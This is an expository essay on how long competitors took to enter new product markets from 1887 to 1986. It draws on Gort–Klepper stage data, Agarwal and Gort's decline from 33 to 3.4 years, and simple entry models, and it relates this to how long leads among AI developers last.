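# How quickly competitors follow a new product: the fall in entry times from 1887 to 1986 and what it says about AI

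## From a product's launch to its first competitors

At the turn of the twentieth century, the first seller of a new kind of product in the United States had almost 33 years, on average, before competitors began to enter its market. For products introduced between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) reports both figures, from a study of 46 major product innovations. In artificial intelligence, where a few companies compete to build the most capable models, the comparable questions are how long a developer that pulls ahead has before the others catch up, and whether that time is also shrinking.

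"Catching up" can mean several things, and the two averages measure only one of them.

### Four dates in the life of a product

A new product starts as an invention, when somebody has the idea and works out how to build it. Its *commercial introduction* comes later, when it is first sold. *Competitive entry* begins when producers other than the first one or few enter the market. Widespread use may come long after that. The personal computer went through all four stages within living memory, and *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) gives the dates.

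| Point | Personal computer |
|---|---|
| Invention | Concept in the 1950s, technically possible in the 1960s |
| Commercial introduction | 1974 (the Mark-8 and the MCM-70) |
| Competitive entry | From 1975 (the Altair 8800) |
| Widespread use | Sales take off in 1982 |

The *entry lag* is the time from a product's commercial introduction to when competitors start to enter the market, whatever the cause of the delay. For the personal computer it was about a year at most, since two different machines went on sale in 1974.

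The entry lag excludes the time before a product's first sale, which can be long. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) gives two extremes. An inventor built the first electric dishwasher in 1889, but no dishwasher reached the market until 1912. The trash compactor was patented in 1970 and went on sale the next year. Potential competitors therefore had 23 years to think about dishwashers before the entry lag began, but only one year to think about trash compactors.

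A competitor that enters soon after a launch may have re-created the product with knowledge that came, directly or indirectly, from the pioneer (*imitation*), or it may have been working on something similar before the pioneer launched (*parallel development*). The length of the entry lag doesn't distinguish between the two.

Even the date of the first sale can be uncertain. Bayus and colleagues date the start of the dishwasher market to 1915, three years later than Kohli and colleagues do. A three-year difference hardly matters for a lag of 33 years, but it would be most of a lag of 3.4 years.

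The measure also excludes what happens after competitors enter. Americans bought more than 3 million personal computers in 1982, nearly four times as many as the year before, but the market had already been crowded for years. The number of firms peaked at 93 between 1974 and 1981, and in an average year about 40% of them were new.

Competitors normally seem to enter a new product's market before sales surge. Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus studied 30 successful product innovations in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, the number of competing firms rose before sales surged in every one of those markets. Agarwal and Bayus argue that the first versions of a product are primitive, and that more customers buy it after new firms improve it and sometimes cut its price.

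The order of events does not establish the cause, though, because firms might enter in large numbers when they expect a boom. Bayus and colleagues argue that heavy patenting in a young market signals future profit and draws firms in before there are significant sales, while rapidly falling prices deter them.

### More producers or more users

Economists call the spread of an innovation "diffusion". *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation* (Gort and Konakayama, 1978) distinguishes two kinds. *Diffusion in production* is an increase in the number of firms that make the product, which the paper equates with *net entry*, the number of firms entering a market minus the number leaving it in the same period. *Diffusion in use* is an increase in the number of people or firms that use the product. With hybrid corn, diffusion in production occurs when a new seed company starts to sell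 it, and diffusion in use occurs when another farmer plants it.

A competitor can enter a market decades before most households own the product. Raytheon released the first microwave oven, the Radarange, for commercial kitchens in 1947 (Marsh, 2022). EBSCO's *Microwave ovens invented* dates the first household model to 1955, eight years later. It was made by Tappan, a stove company with a licence from Raytheon, according to MIT Technology Review. The oven sold badly. IEEE Spectrum's *A history of the microwave oven* reports that only about a quarter of U.S. households owned a microwave oven in 1986, and that 90% did in 1997, about four decades after Tappan's model came out.

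Agarwal and Gort's averages cover only production. In AI, production concerns how many developers can build a model of a given ability, while use concerns how many people type questions into a chatbot. A chatbot can have a huge number of users while only one company knows how to make it, or dozens of companies might be able to make one that hardly anybody wants.

Part of the reason people confuse the two is that the same mathematics fits both. Suppose *N* firms could conceivably make a product and *n* of them already do. Every firm in the market is evidence to the outsiders that there is money in it, which Gort and Konakayama call the "demonstration effect". In the simplest version of their model, each outsider's chance of entering in a short span of time is therefore proportional to *n*, say *a* × *n*, and each existing producer has a fixed chance *b* of leaving. The number of producers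 then changes at the rate

d*n*/d*t* = *a n* (*N* − *n*) − *b n*

In an invented example, there are 100 potential producers, *a* = 0.005 and *b* = 0.1 per year. With 2 firms in the market, about one firm enters each year and almost none leave. With 40 firms, 12 enter and 4 leave. Growth stops at 80 firms, where entries and exits balance. The number of firms follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off.

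Zvi Griliches had used the same curve in 1957 to describe how hybrid corn spread among farmers. In Gort and Konakayama's full model, production differs because firms already in the market build up experience and customer goodwill, which makes entry harder for the next firm. A farmer who has planted hybrid corn for ten years does nothing to stop a neighbour from starting. Gort and Konakayama tested the model on six products, including DDT, television receivers and transistors, and found that existing producers encouraged entry by their example but hindered it through their accumulated experience. Six products from the 1940s to the 1960s are weak evidence for a general law, but both effects are plausible for many other products.

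Their data begin only once entry has taken off. They left out the period from commercial introduction to the arrival of competitors, which they said "varies greatly in duration". Agarwal and Gort later measured this period.

### What being first is worth

A *first-mover advantage* is a benefit in cost, market share, profit or survival that a firm gains by entering a market first, which normally means being the first to sell, not the first to invent. It differs from the entry lag, which is only a length of time. A firm may have a market to itself for thirty years because nobody can match it, or because nobody else thinks the market is worth entering.

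Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery pushed researchers to explain where a first mover's advantage is supposed to come from. *First Movers Advantages* (1988), their first review of the subject, identified three sources, and they added a fourth a decade later. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, their 2012 handbook chapter, describes all four.

One is proprietary technology, which a pioneer can protect with patents, with secrecy, or by moving down the "learning curve" (the fall in costs that comes with practice) so quickly that others can't match its costs. Patents work well in only some industries. Where technology moves fast, none of these protections lasts long, because a rival can skip the pioneer's version and build a better one.

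A pioneer can also take scarce resources before anyone else wants them, such as raw materials, good locations, and even a place in customers' minds. In a 2010 encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage*, Lieberman found this idea appealing in theory but concluded that it seldom gives a large advantage in practice. The later chapter is more favourable, at least about customers' minds. It cites a field study of discount grocers in Trondheim, Norway, where the pioneer kept an edge even though the rival chains' stores were much the same.

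Switching costs are whatever a customer must spend or give up to change supplier. A company that has trained its staff on one firm's machines and bought software for them will not switch for a small discount. Airlines deliberately create the same reluctance with frequent-flyer programs.

The late addition was network effects, which exist when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The pioneer gets the first chance to attract those users, but it may not succeed. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 45 office products and consumer durables in which network effects shortened the pioneer's survival on average, though they lengthened it for the more radical and technology-intensive products. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* suggests that going first on a new platform is risky because the pioneer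 has to guess what customers will want, and a wrong guess is hard to undo.

Followers have advantages of their own, and Lieberman and Montgomery think these are often the stronger ones. Competitors learn from the pioneer when engineers change jobs, researchers publish and customers talk, and they can also buy the product and take it apart. Early on, nobody knows which technical approach will work or which features buyers care about, and the pioneer spends its own money finding out. Many industries eventually converge on a "dominant design", a format that suits most customers at a reasonable cost, and a follower that enters at that point avoids the failed experiments. Early entrants also have to teach buyers what the product is for and build whatever it needs around it. Latecomers can then sell to the same buyers without that expense.

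A pioneer has reason to move slowly if it has sunk money into one kind of factory, or if a better product would undercut one it already sells at a profit. A shift in the market can also hurt a pioneer. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines but was left behind once banks needed systems for electronic funds transfer.

Whether pioneers or followers do better depends a good deal on the measure. In U.S. money market funds, which are easy to copy, first movers had an average market share of 29.2%, second movers 19.2% and third movers 5.7%. A study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite found that pioneers had higher profits than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. In 1993, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied the histories of 36 product categories and found that 47% of pioneers failed. Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of the labels in that study,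 which treats Xerox as a latecomer to copiers, while they would call it the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Even so, pioneers that fail early tend to drop out of the records, and a successful follower then gets the credit for having been first. In 2026, Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

### Why the length of a lead matters

Lieberman and Montgomery report that the longer competitors take to arrive, the larger the pioneer's advantage in market share. But a pioneer faces a trade-off, which Bayus described to MIT Sloan Management Review. It can own most of a market that it grows alone, or a small part of a larger one that its followers help to build. Makers of compact disc players took the second course, agreeing on common technical standards so that music publishers would release discs in one format. They may have given up some proprietary technology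 and pricing power to do it.

For policymakers, the same trade-off concerns buyers. While one firm has the market, it can charge monopoly prices and the product may improve slowly, but the prospect of monopoly profits also helps to encourage invention. Gort and Konakayama doubted that public policy could do much about the forces that govern entry once it is under way, but thought it might have a greater effect on how long the first competitors take to appear.

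AI developers rarely open a new market in Agarwal and Gort's sense. They mostly release better versions of products that others already sell. Lieberman and Montgomery treat this as a separate case, a new "generation" of an existing product, and give memory chips and game consoles as examples. For AI, the nearest equivalent to an entry lag is the time between one developer's model reaching a given score and another developer's model matching it.

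That gap limits how long a developer can charge extra for having the best model, and so how much it can sensibly spend on building one. The gap also matters for safety. If a new model can do something dangerous, its developer can restrict who uses it and watch for misuse. Those precautions cover only its own model, so they are no longer enough once a second developer can build one that does the same. A government that wants rules in place before then has about as long as the lead lasts.

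## The Gort–Klepper product histories and their five stages

Measuring how long competitors take to follow a new product requires a rule for when that period ends. The economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper worked one out in the 1970s. Their 1982 paper, *Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations*, used the histories of 46 products to divide the life of a market into five stages. The entry lag is the length of stage one.

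### Counting producers in a trade directory

Gort and Klepper counted the producers of each product year by year in *Thomas' Register of American Manufacturers*, a directory that buyers consulted to find suppliers. Official statistics are too coarse for such counts. For example, the U.S. census category for electric housewares and fans includes electric shavers among its 67 products (Jovanovic and Tse 2009, *Entry and Exit Echoes*).

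Gort and Konakayama, who took their six products from the same 46 histories, report that industry experts and trade publications supplemented the producer counts. The Patent Office supplied the number of patents issued each year, and prices and output came from government reports, trade publications and manufacturers. The producer counts are the most complete part of the data. Only six of the 46 products had figures for firms, patents, prices and output over the whole period Gort and Konakayama wanted to study.

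In these counts, a firm exits when it stops making the product, even if it still makes other things. Agarwal and Gort (1996), in *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms*, note that the register records offers to sell, so a manufacturer that stops production but still sells from stock stays in the count. They expect this to make exit look slightly rarer than it does in census data.

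### The rule that separates the stages

The stages depend on the rate of net entry, meaning whether the number of producers is flat, rising or falling. Agarwal and Gort's 1996 paper applied this rule to 25 products, with counts up to 1991. The last column of the table below compares the number of firms in each stage with the product's average over its life. A product that averaged 50 firms would typically have had about 10 in stage one and 79 in stage three.

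| Period | Net entry | Mean length (years) | Median length (years) | Firms, relative to lifetime average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | Low; one or a few sellers | 9.8 | 7 | 0.20 |
| Stage two, first part | High and accelerating | 13.7 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Stage two, second part | Positive but slowing | 5.8 | 3.5 | 1.39 |
| Stage three | Around zero | 6.4 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Stage four, first part | Negative, with losses accelerating | 10.1 | 9 | 1.24 |
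| Stage four, second part | Negative, with losses slowing | 7.1 | 7 | 0.91 |
| Stage five (to 1991) | No steady trend | 15.0 | 10 | 1.07 |

**Stage one** begins with the first sale and ends when entry takes off, which can be years after the first rival appears. Until then, the market has one seller or at most a few. The stage's mean length was 9.76 years and its median 7, because a few long waits pulled up the average. Of the 2,985 firms that entered the 25 markets, 331 entered during stage one, or about 13 per product including the original sellers. Gort and Konakayama's description of it as the period in which the original producers have no competitors is therefore too strict.

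**Stage two** is the rush of new firms into the market. In an average year, new entrants equalled 21% of the firms already there, while only 5% left. Nearly half of all entrants (1,436) arrived in this stage. In television manufacturing, an example from Klepper's workshop slides, 72 U.S. firms entered between 1946 and 1948 and another 84 between 1949 and 1957. Gort and Konakayama's six products took 8 to 12 years to go from the start of the rush, or from the first year with complete data, to their peak number of producers. Stage two took longer in the larger sample, about 19 years.

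**Stage three** is a plateau. Entry drops to 6% a year and exit rises to 7%, so the number of firms hardly changes. Many markets skip this stage and go straight from growth to decline.

**Stage four** is the "shakeout", when the number of producers falls. Entry is at its lowest, 5% a year, but the decline comes mainly from exit, which rises to 11%. Industry output generally keeps growing, because the remaining firms and some new ones more than replace the lost capacity. Gort and Klepper started the stage only when net entry had been negative "for an appreciable length of time", in Jovanovic and Tse's words, so an observer can identify its start only in hindsight.

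**Stage five** is maturity. Firms still enter at 9% a year and leave at 6%, and the total number can change a lot, but it has no consistent trend. The stage lasts until something fundamental disturbs the market again.

A firm's chance of survival depended on the stage in which it entered. Stage-one entrants were about 20% more likely to survive for ten years than the average firm in their market. Stage-three entrants were 27% less likely, since they entered when the number of firms was at its peak, shortly before the shakeout.

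### Phonograph records, from 1887

Phonograph records went through all five stages. *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006), an earlier version of their 2009 paper, reproduces enough of Gort and Klepper's dates to reconstruct the sequence. The shakeout ran from 1923 to 1934. It began when records had been on sale for 36 years, so they first went on sale in 1887. Its midpoint came 8.5 years after the start of stage two, so the rush began in about 1920.

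Stage one therefore lasted about 33 years, and stages two and three together took three. Jovanovic and Tse also searched a later set of counts for years when entry or exit was far above trend. They found surges of entry into record-making in 1917 and 1921, on either side of the 1920 date.

Agarwal and Gort give the rates of entry and exit, though they drew the stage boundaries from their own counts, so the years may not match exactly. During the rush, entrants equalled 27% of existing record makers each year and leavers 5%, which is fast enough to double the number of firms in three and a half years. There was hardly a plateau, because in the period they label stage three, 19% of firms were already leaving each year and only 8% were arriving.

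In stage four the figures were 17% and 8%. At that pace, a market of 100 firms would shrink to about 35 after eleven years. Exits surged in 1933, at the low point of the Depression. Records were one of the exceptions in which output also fell during the shakeout.

After that the market settled, with entry averaging 8% a year and exit 6%. There were bursts of entry in 1948, when the long-playing record came out, and in 1975, and bursts of exit in 1959 and 1973–74.

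In the later counts, the first sale of records is in 1908, not 1887. If takeoff still came in 1920, stage one would last 12 years instead of 33.

### Rebuilding the data

Rajshree Agarwal produced those later counts by rebuilding the series from the register. Agarwal's (1998) *Evolutionary trends of industry variables* covers 33 products up to 1991, almost twenty years after the original data end. Thirty-one came from Gort and Klepper's pool, and Agarwal added contact lenses and video cassette recorders to include more recent markets.

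Fifteen of the original 46 products dropped out. For nylon, computers, telemeters and solar batteries, the register's listing was missing in some years or the product's definition had changed too much. DDT and cryogenic tanks disappeared from the market after 1973. Agarwal merged penicillin and streptomycin into the broader category of antibiotics, and left out a few other products for lack of time.

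Agarwal did not sort the years into stages, which avoids any judgement about where one ends and the next begins. She fitted a curve to the number of firms in each market:

number of firms = *d*₁ + *d*₂ × age + *d*₃ × age²

If the number of firms in a market rises and then falls, *d*₂ should be positive and *d*₃ negative. For antibiotics, which she dates to 1948, the fitted values are 5.35, 1.37 and −0.024. The curve starts at about 5 firms and peaks at about 25 when the market is 29 years old. The actual count peaked earlier, at 20 years.

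Twenty-five of the 33 products had the expected signs. Electric shavers did not, because their number of makers peaked in the fifth year, too early for such a smooth curve to capture. Seven products had no peak at all by 1991, among them ball-point pens, heat pumps and video cassette recorders. Prices and quantities were more regular. In the 17 products with usable data, prices fell by an average of almost 10% in the first year, but by less than 1% a year after three decades. Growth in the quantity sold slowed from about 28% to under 5%.

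Agarwal concludes that the original findings are "remarkably robust", and they do hold for most of these products. The longer series matters because 17 of the products had not reached their last stage when Gort and Klepper stopped counting. But the rebuilt data come from the same directory and nearly the same list of products, so they are a better check on the original counts than on whether other kinds of market behave the same way. Leaving out products that vanished also biases the sample towards markets that lasted.

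Agarwal and Gort's 2001 study also covers 46 products. The two lists almost certainly differ, because the original counts end in 1973 and the 2001 study includes products introduced as late as 1986.

### Knowledge inside and outside the market

The counts show entry and exit moving in opposite directions for years at a time. Agarwal and Gort argue that the textbook account of entry, which starts with costs and demand, can't explain this pattern. In that account, firms enter while they can make money and stop once the market has as many producers of an efficient size as its customers can support.

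Gort and Klepper explain entry and exit by who holds the useful knowledge. Existing producers have knowledge gained by making and selling the product, which Agarwal calls "type 1 information". Independent inventors and firms in other businesses hold useful knowledge from outside the market ("type 2 information"). While the outside knowledge is worth more, an outsider can enter with something the existing producers lack. Once the producers' own knowledge is worth more, newcomers start at a disadvantage, entry nearly stops and the less efficient firms leave.

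The balance shifts partly because only firms that make the product build up experience with it, and partly because the kind of innovation changes. Gort and Klepper found that technical change tends to peak twice, in stages two and four. A far larger share of the innovations in stage two came from outsiders, and these were more often fundamental changes that other firms could adopt. Innovations in stage four were more often refinements, which tend to depend on a firm's private know-how. For example, an outsider who thinks of a better cutting head for an electric shaver can start a company around it, but a better way to adjust one manufacturer's grinding machines is of little use to anyone else. Innovation can therefore draw firms into a market early on and later drive some of them out.

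Some later evidence fits Gort and Klepper's account. Agarwal's doctoral thesis found that existing producers' share of patents rose between stages two and four. Agarwal and Gort found that in 16 high-technology products, 80% of new entrants survived for four years, against 75% of established firms. In nine other products, the figures were 71% and 76%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If only experience mattered, entrants should do worse everywhere. Their better record in high-technology markets suggests that many brought valuable knowledge with them, but this evidence is indirect because nobody measured that knowledge.

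The timing of patents is harder to interpret. In 11 of the 20 high-technology products that Agarwal examined, patenting peaked while the number of firms was falling. She suggests that competition may have become fiercer, or that firms may have run out of big ideas and patented many small ones instead.

Agarwal and Gort note that as a market ages, trade journals start to cover it and experienced technicians become available for hire, so a newcomer no longer has to learn everything by doing it. On its own, this should make older markets easier to enter, yet entry is lowest in stage four. If Gort and Klepper are right, existing firms must gain more from their private refinements than newcomers gain from published information and experienced hires.

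Other economists explain the shakeout without this shift in knowledge, and Klepper himself later emphasised firm size. Firms that enter early grow first, bigger firms have more reason to innovate, and innovation makes them bigger. In television manufacturing, 7 of the 72 firms that entered in 1946–48 became industry leaders, compared with 1 of the 84 that entered in the next nine years.

Jovanovic and Tse instead attribute the shakeout to obsolete machinery. Firms that bought equipment during the same early burst of investment find it obsolete at about the same time, and some quit rather than replace it. Faster technical progress should then bring an earlier shakeout, and it did in the eight products with suitable data. The price of fluorescent lamps fell by 21% a year and their shakeout began after two years, while zipper prices fell by 4% a year and the shakeout began after 63 years. Eight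 products is a small sample, and the model assumes that falling prices reflect technical progress.

These rival theories mostly explain why firms leave a market, while the entry lag depends on why they don't enter sooner. Gort and Klepper's theory implies that stage one should last until enough useful knowledge exists outside the original producers, so anything that spreads this knowledge faster should shorten it. But stage one can also be long simply because the product has few customers. Jovanovic and Tse note that cars sold in very small numbers at first and that sales took years to develop. We can't tell from producer counts alone whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of customers delayed entry.

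### Stage one in older and newer products

Gort and Klepper's products went on sale over more than half a century, so their dates also show whether stage one was getting shorter. Jovanovic and Tse reproduce enough of the dates to calculate the stage's approximate length for six products, by the same subtraction as for phonograph records.

| Product | First sale | Start of stage two | Length of stage one |
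|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1887 | 1920 | 33 years |
| Zippers | 1910 or earlier | Not known | More than 25 years |
| Electric shavers | 1930 | 1936 | 6 years |
| Styrene | 1935 | 1957–58 | About 22 years |
| Nylon | 1939 | 1952 | 13 years |
| Ball-point pens | 1945 | 1955 | 10 years |

The two oldest products had the longest waits before competitors entered in large numbers. The four from 1930–45 had an average wait of about 13 years, less than half as long. But waits varied widely within that group. Styrene, a raw material for plastics, went on sale five years after the electric shaver, and its wait was nearly four times as long. Because there are only two early products, the comparison also depends heavily on their launch dates.

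Agarwal and Gort's average of 9.76 years comes from a larger sample, but most of the products in it date from the mid-20th century. By Agarwal's dates, only five of the 25 were on sale before 1930: phonograph records, combination locks, outboard motors, gyroscopes and polariscopes (instruments for examining polarised light).

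## The fall from 33 years to 3.4 years, and its causes

In their 2001 study, Agarwal and Gort compared *cohorts*, groups of products introduced within the same span of years. The average entry lag fell from almost 33 years for products introduced around the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for those introduced in 1967–86.

Agarwal and Gort's regression put the rate of decline at 0.0293 per year, according to *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, in which Poletti, Engelland and Ling later tried to extend the record to 2004. Agarwal and Gort attribute the decline mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and partly to the growth of markets.

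### The products behind the averages

The 46 products in the 2001 study are almost certainly not the 46 that Gort and Klepper studied. Of the 33 products whose histories Agarwal rebuilt, only the video cassette recorder went on sale after 1958. Poletti and colleagues report that the 3.4-year average comes from five products, so at least four of them must be outside Agarwal's 33.

A later list by Bayus and colleagues suggests where the additional products in the 2001 sample came from. It includes seven products from the right years: home microwave ovens, computer monitors, personal computers, video cassette recorders, compact disc players, cellular telephones and optical disc drives. Agarwal's 33 products, plus those on this list that she had not already covered and that went on sale in or after 1887, come to 47, one more than the 2001 total. If Agarwal and Gort built their sample in roughly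 this way, its most recent products are almost all electronics.

The 3.4-year average comes from only five products. If competitors had taken ten years longer to enter the market for just one of them, the average would have been 5.4 years. The dates of this last group are also unclear, since Poletti and colleagues place it in 1980–84 and Agarwal and Gort place it in 1967–86.

The average for the turn of the century probably also comes from just a few products. Phonograph records are likely the oldest of them, since the study begins in 1887, and competitors took either 33 or 12 years to enter that market, depending on the launch date used. If the true average for early products were 12 years, the lag would have fallen by a factor of three and a half instead of almost ten.

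### The pace of the decline

The midpoint of the last cohort is the end of 1976. Suppose the midpoint of the first cohort was 80 years earlier and the lag shrank by the same proportion every year. The rate of decline is then

ln(33 / 3.4) / 80 = 0.028

or about 2.8% a year, which halves the lag roughly every 24 years. The exact dates of the first cohort make little difference. Midpoints 70 years apart would give 3.2% a year, and midpoints 85 years apart would give 2.6%.

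The figure of 0.0293 in the regression must describe a proportional change, most likely because Agarwal and Gort used the logarithm of the lag. It then means a decline of 2.9% a year, very close to the rate between the two averages. If it meant years of lag lost per calendar year, the lag would have fallen by only 2.3 years in 80 years.

Poletti and colleagues seem to have missed this. They compare the figure with a slope of 0.031, which they did measure in years of lag per calendar year, from their own sample of later products, and conclude that the two rates match. The similarity is probably a coincidence.

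The decline seems to have continued throughout the century. If the lag fell steadily by 2.8% a year, it would have been just under 10 years for a product that went on sale in 1940, the median launch year among Agarwal's 33 products. In Agarwal and Gort's 1996 sample, stage one lasted 9.76 years on average. The two samples overlap because they come from much the same pool, so their agreement is only a check on consistency, but it counts against the idea that the lag collapsed all at once.

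Extending the same line to a product launched in 2026 gives a lag of about ten months. This estimate extrapolates 40 years past the end of the data, from a trend whose last point depends on five products.

### A simple model of the wait

A small model shows how much would have to change to shorten the lag this much. Suppose *N* firms could enter a new market, and each has the same small chance *p* per year of doing so, independently of the others. The chance per year that a first competitor enters, given that none has yet, is the *entry hazard*. Here it is about *N* × *p*. The chance that nobody has entered after *t* years is e^(−*Npt*), and the average wait is

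average wait = 1 / (*N* × *p*)

With 30 possible entrants, each with a 0.001 chance of entering in a given year, the entry hazard is 0.03 and the average wait is 33 years. With 90 possible entrants and a chance of 0.003 each, the hazard is 0.27 and the average wait is 3.7 years. Tripling both numbers is enough to explain nearly all of the fall.

| | Turn of the century | 1967–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 33 years | 3.4 years |
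| Entry hazard, per year | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Median wait implied by the model | 23 years | 2.4 years |
| Chance of no competitor after ten years | 74% | 5% |

A tripling over eighty years is a fairly modest change. The U.S. population roughly tripled between the 1900 and 1980 censuses, so the number of possible entrants would only have had to grow as fast as the population. Each one's chance of entering would also have had to triple.

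The model is crude, but it closely matches the median wait for stage one in the 1996 sample. With a constant hazard, the median wait is 69% of the average, which would be about 6.8 years for that stage. The actual median was 7 years.

The 3.4-year average is uncertain because it comes from only five products. Even if the model's assumptions hold exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 1.7 to 10.5 years. The upper end is still less than a third of 33 years, so the fall is unlikely to be due only to chance in the last five products.

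The model gives the wait for the first competitor, but the entry lag lasts until entry takes off, and Jovanovic and Tse note that a market usually has two or three producers before then. If takeoff required three newcomers instead of one, the average wait would be three times as long for the same *N* and *p*. To match the observed lags, the hazards in the table would have to be three times as high in both periods, so their ratio would stay the same.

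The model can't separate *N*, the number of possible entrants, from *p*, each one's chance of entering. A tenfold rise in either would shorten the wait by the same amount. Agarwal and Gort's explanation is mostly about *p*, so it needs evidence beyond the two averages.

### Why the wait might have grown

The fall in the lag wasn't obvious in advance, because several developments of the twentieth century could have lengthened it. Agarwal and Gort considered reasons for it to lengthen as well as reasons for it to shrink.

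Products became more complex, research on them became more expensive, and factories needed more capital. A competent machine shop that could probably copy a mechanical device from 1900 could not copy a jet engine. Each of these changes reduces the number of firms that could plausibly enter, or makes each firm less likely to try.

The jet engine shows why these forces may matter less than they seem to. In Bayus and colleagues' data, turbojets went on sale in 1948, and six firms were making them by 1950. Turbojets were difficult to make, but there were probably already aircraft-engine makers with most of the skills. Complexity delays entry much less when a neighbouring industry has the relevant knowledge than when only the pioneer has it. Bayus and colleagues also cite studies that found substantial entry even in industries that need a lot of capital.

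A complex product may also depend on parts that other companies have yet to perfect. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of the machines that print circuit patterns onto computer chips. Firms that were early with a new generation of machine failed when outside suppliers had not yet solved technical problems with the masks and light-sensitive coatings it needed. Such problems also hold back the pioneer's rivals.

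Experience could have become a larger barrier to entry as production grew more technical. Lieberman (1989) found that experience strongly reduced costs in 39 chemical processing industries, but late entrants still got in because knowledge of the production process spread to them.

Network effects became more important as the information economy grew. The early spreadsheet market suggests that they mostly don't deter rivals from entering, though in principle they could. VisiCalc, the first easy-to-use spreadsheet program, went on sale in May 1979, and computer makers were keen to bundle it with their machines. Poletti and colleagues describe how this arrangement kept better programs from winning customers. Even so, SuperCalc arrived nine months after VisiCalc, and Microsoft's Multiplan after 30 months. A pioneer can therefore keep most of its customers for years even when the entry lag is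 very short.

Patents are the most obvious legal barrier to competitors, but many new products have no patent protection. *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025) reviews surveys in which only about 18% of U.S. firms that do research seek any patent protection. Firms with relevant patents introduce 23% of new consumer products. Even famous patents did not always stop competitors. The Selden patent led to major lawsuits among early car makers, but it hardly affected the industry's growth, and a court later overturned it. Decades later, Compaq and other makers of personal computers worked around IBM's intellectual property.

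These figures make it doubtful that weaker patents explain the shorter lag, because patents may never have kept most competitors out. Drugs are an exception, and Agarwal and Gort's sample includes some patented drugs.

### What made entry easier

Agarwal and Gort's main explanation is that first movers lost part of their "absolute cost advantages". A firm has an absolute cost advantage when it can make a product for less than a newcomer could at any scale of production. This advantage often comes from know-how. Suppose a pioneer makes a razor for $10 and sells it for $13, while an outsider working out the process alone would spend $14 and so stays out of the market. If hiring one of the pioneer's engineers cuts the outsider's cost to $12, it has a reason to enter, even though the pioneer can still make the razor for less.

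A pioneer's know-how leaks out through job changes, publications and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works). A survey of 130 lines of business, cited by Jovanovic and Wang, also lists technical meetings, patent documents and licences. Lieberman and Montgomery add plant tours, and they cite Edwin Mansfield's finding that detailed information about new products tended to leak within a year.

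Most of these channels probably widened during the twentieth century, as the number of trained engineers grew, more of them changed employers, and technical publishing expanded. But the survey and Mansfield's work both date from the 1980s, when the lag was already short. They show that knowledge moved easily by then, but there is no similar measurement from 1900 to show that it had moved less easily before.

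Agarwal and Gort's second cause is the growth of markets, which makes entry more profitable. Suppose a newcomer must spend $2 million to start production, expects to win a tenth of the market, and earns $2 on each unit. If customers buy a million units a year, the newcomer recovers the investment in ten years. If they buy five million, it takes two. A product that attracts no competitors in a small market can therefore attract them in a larger one, even if the technology is the same.

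Poletti and colleagues list further causes from the 2001 study: faster spread of information, reverse engineering, more potential entrants, and globalisation. In the simple model, faster spread of information and reverse engineering raise *p*. More potential entrants means a higher *N*, and globalisation also raises *N* if foreign companies can enter. Market growth probably raises both *p* and *N*.

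Bayus and colleagues compiled a list of 30 products from the same period. For each product, it gives the number of years between launch and the surge in sales, and the largest number of firms in the market during that time. The averages below come from those entries.

| Year of first sale | Products | Average years from first sale to surge in sales | Firms gained per year before the surge (median) |
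|---|---|---|---|
| 1849–1921 | 9 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1935–1960 | 14 | 14 | 1.5 |
| 1970–1984 | 7 | 6 | 4.2 |

Firms entered the newest markets about four times as fast as the oldest ones. This supports Agarwal and Gort's finding without relying on a judgement about where stage one ends, although many of the products are probably the same as theirs. Sales also surged sooner, after 6 years instead of 20, so a firm that entered early in the 1970s or 1980s had a much shorter wait for a large market.

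That makes the growth of markets look like more than a supporting cause. But the influence could easily run the other way. Agarwal and Bayus argued that new firms attract customers by improving a product, in which case faster entry would explain why sales surged sooner. The list also contains only successful products. A product from 1980 whose sales took 40 years to surge could not have appeared on a list published in 2007, so the recent averages are somewhat too short.

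Some products did not fit the trend toward faster entry. Radio went on sale in 1919, and 42 firms were in the market within four years. Cars went on sale in 1890, and the industry had 233 producers before sales took off in 1909. The home video cassette recorder, by contrast, had at most six producers in its first six years, from 1974 to 1979.

These cases suggest that some of the decline may well come from a shift toward electronic products rather than from the spread of knowledge. All seven of the newest products are electronic, while most of the oldest are mechanical. Radio, the clearest electronic product among the older ones, had one of the fastest rates of entry on the list. If makers of electronics can move into a neighbouring product more easily than makers of dishwashers or outboard motors can, the average lag would fall because more of the new products were electronic. Measuring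 the effect of this shift would require comparing older and newer products of the same kind, and a sample of 46 is too small for that.

### Evidence from markets where entry has begun

Gort and Konakayama's 1978 study is the closest thing to a direct test of what makes firms enter a new market. Gort and Konakayama start from an equation for the change in the number of producers:

*E*ₜ = *P*ₜ × (*N* − *n*ₜ₋₁) − *X*ₜ × *n*ₜ₋₁

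Here *E* is net entry in year *t*, *N* is the total number of firms that could make the product, and *n* is the number that already do. *P* is an outsider's chance of entering that year, and *X* is a producer's chance of leaving.

If *P* and *X* never change, the market grows fastest on its first day, when the most outsiders remain, and then slows down until it reaches *N* × *P* / (*P* + *X*) firms. If *P* instead rises in proportion to the number of existing producers, the market follows the S-shaped curve described earlier, which economists call logistic. A market that begins with one firm then grows very slowly at first, because outsiders have only one example to follow.

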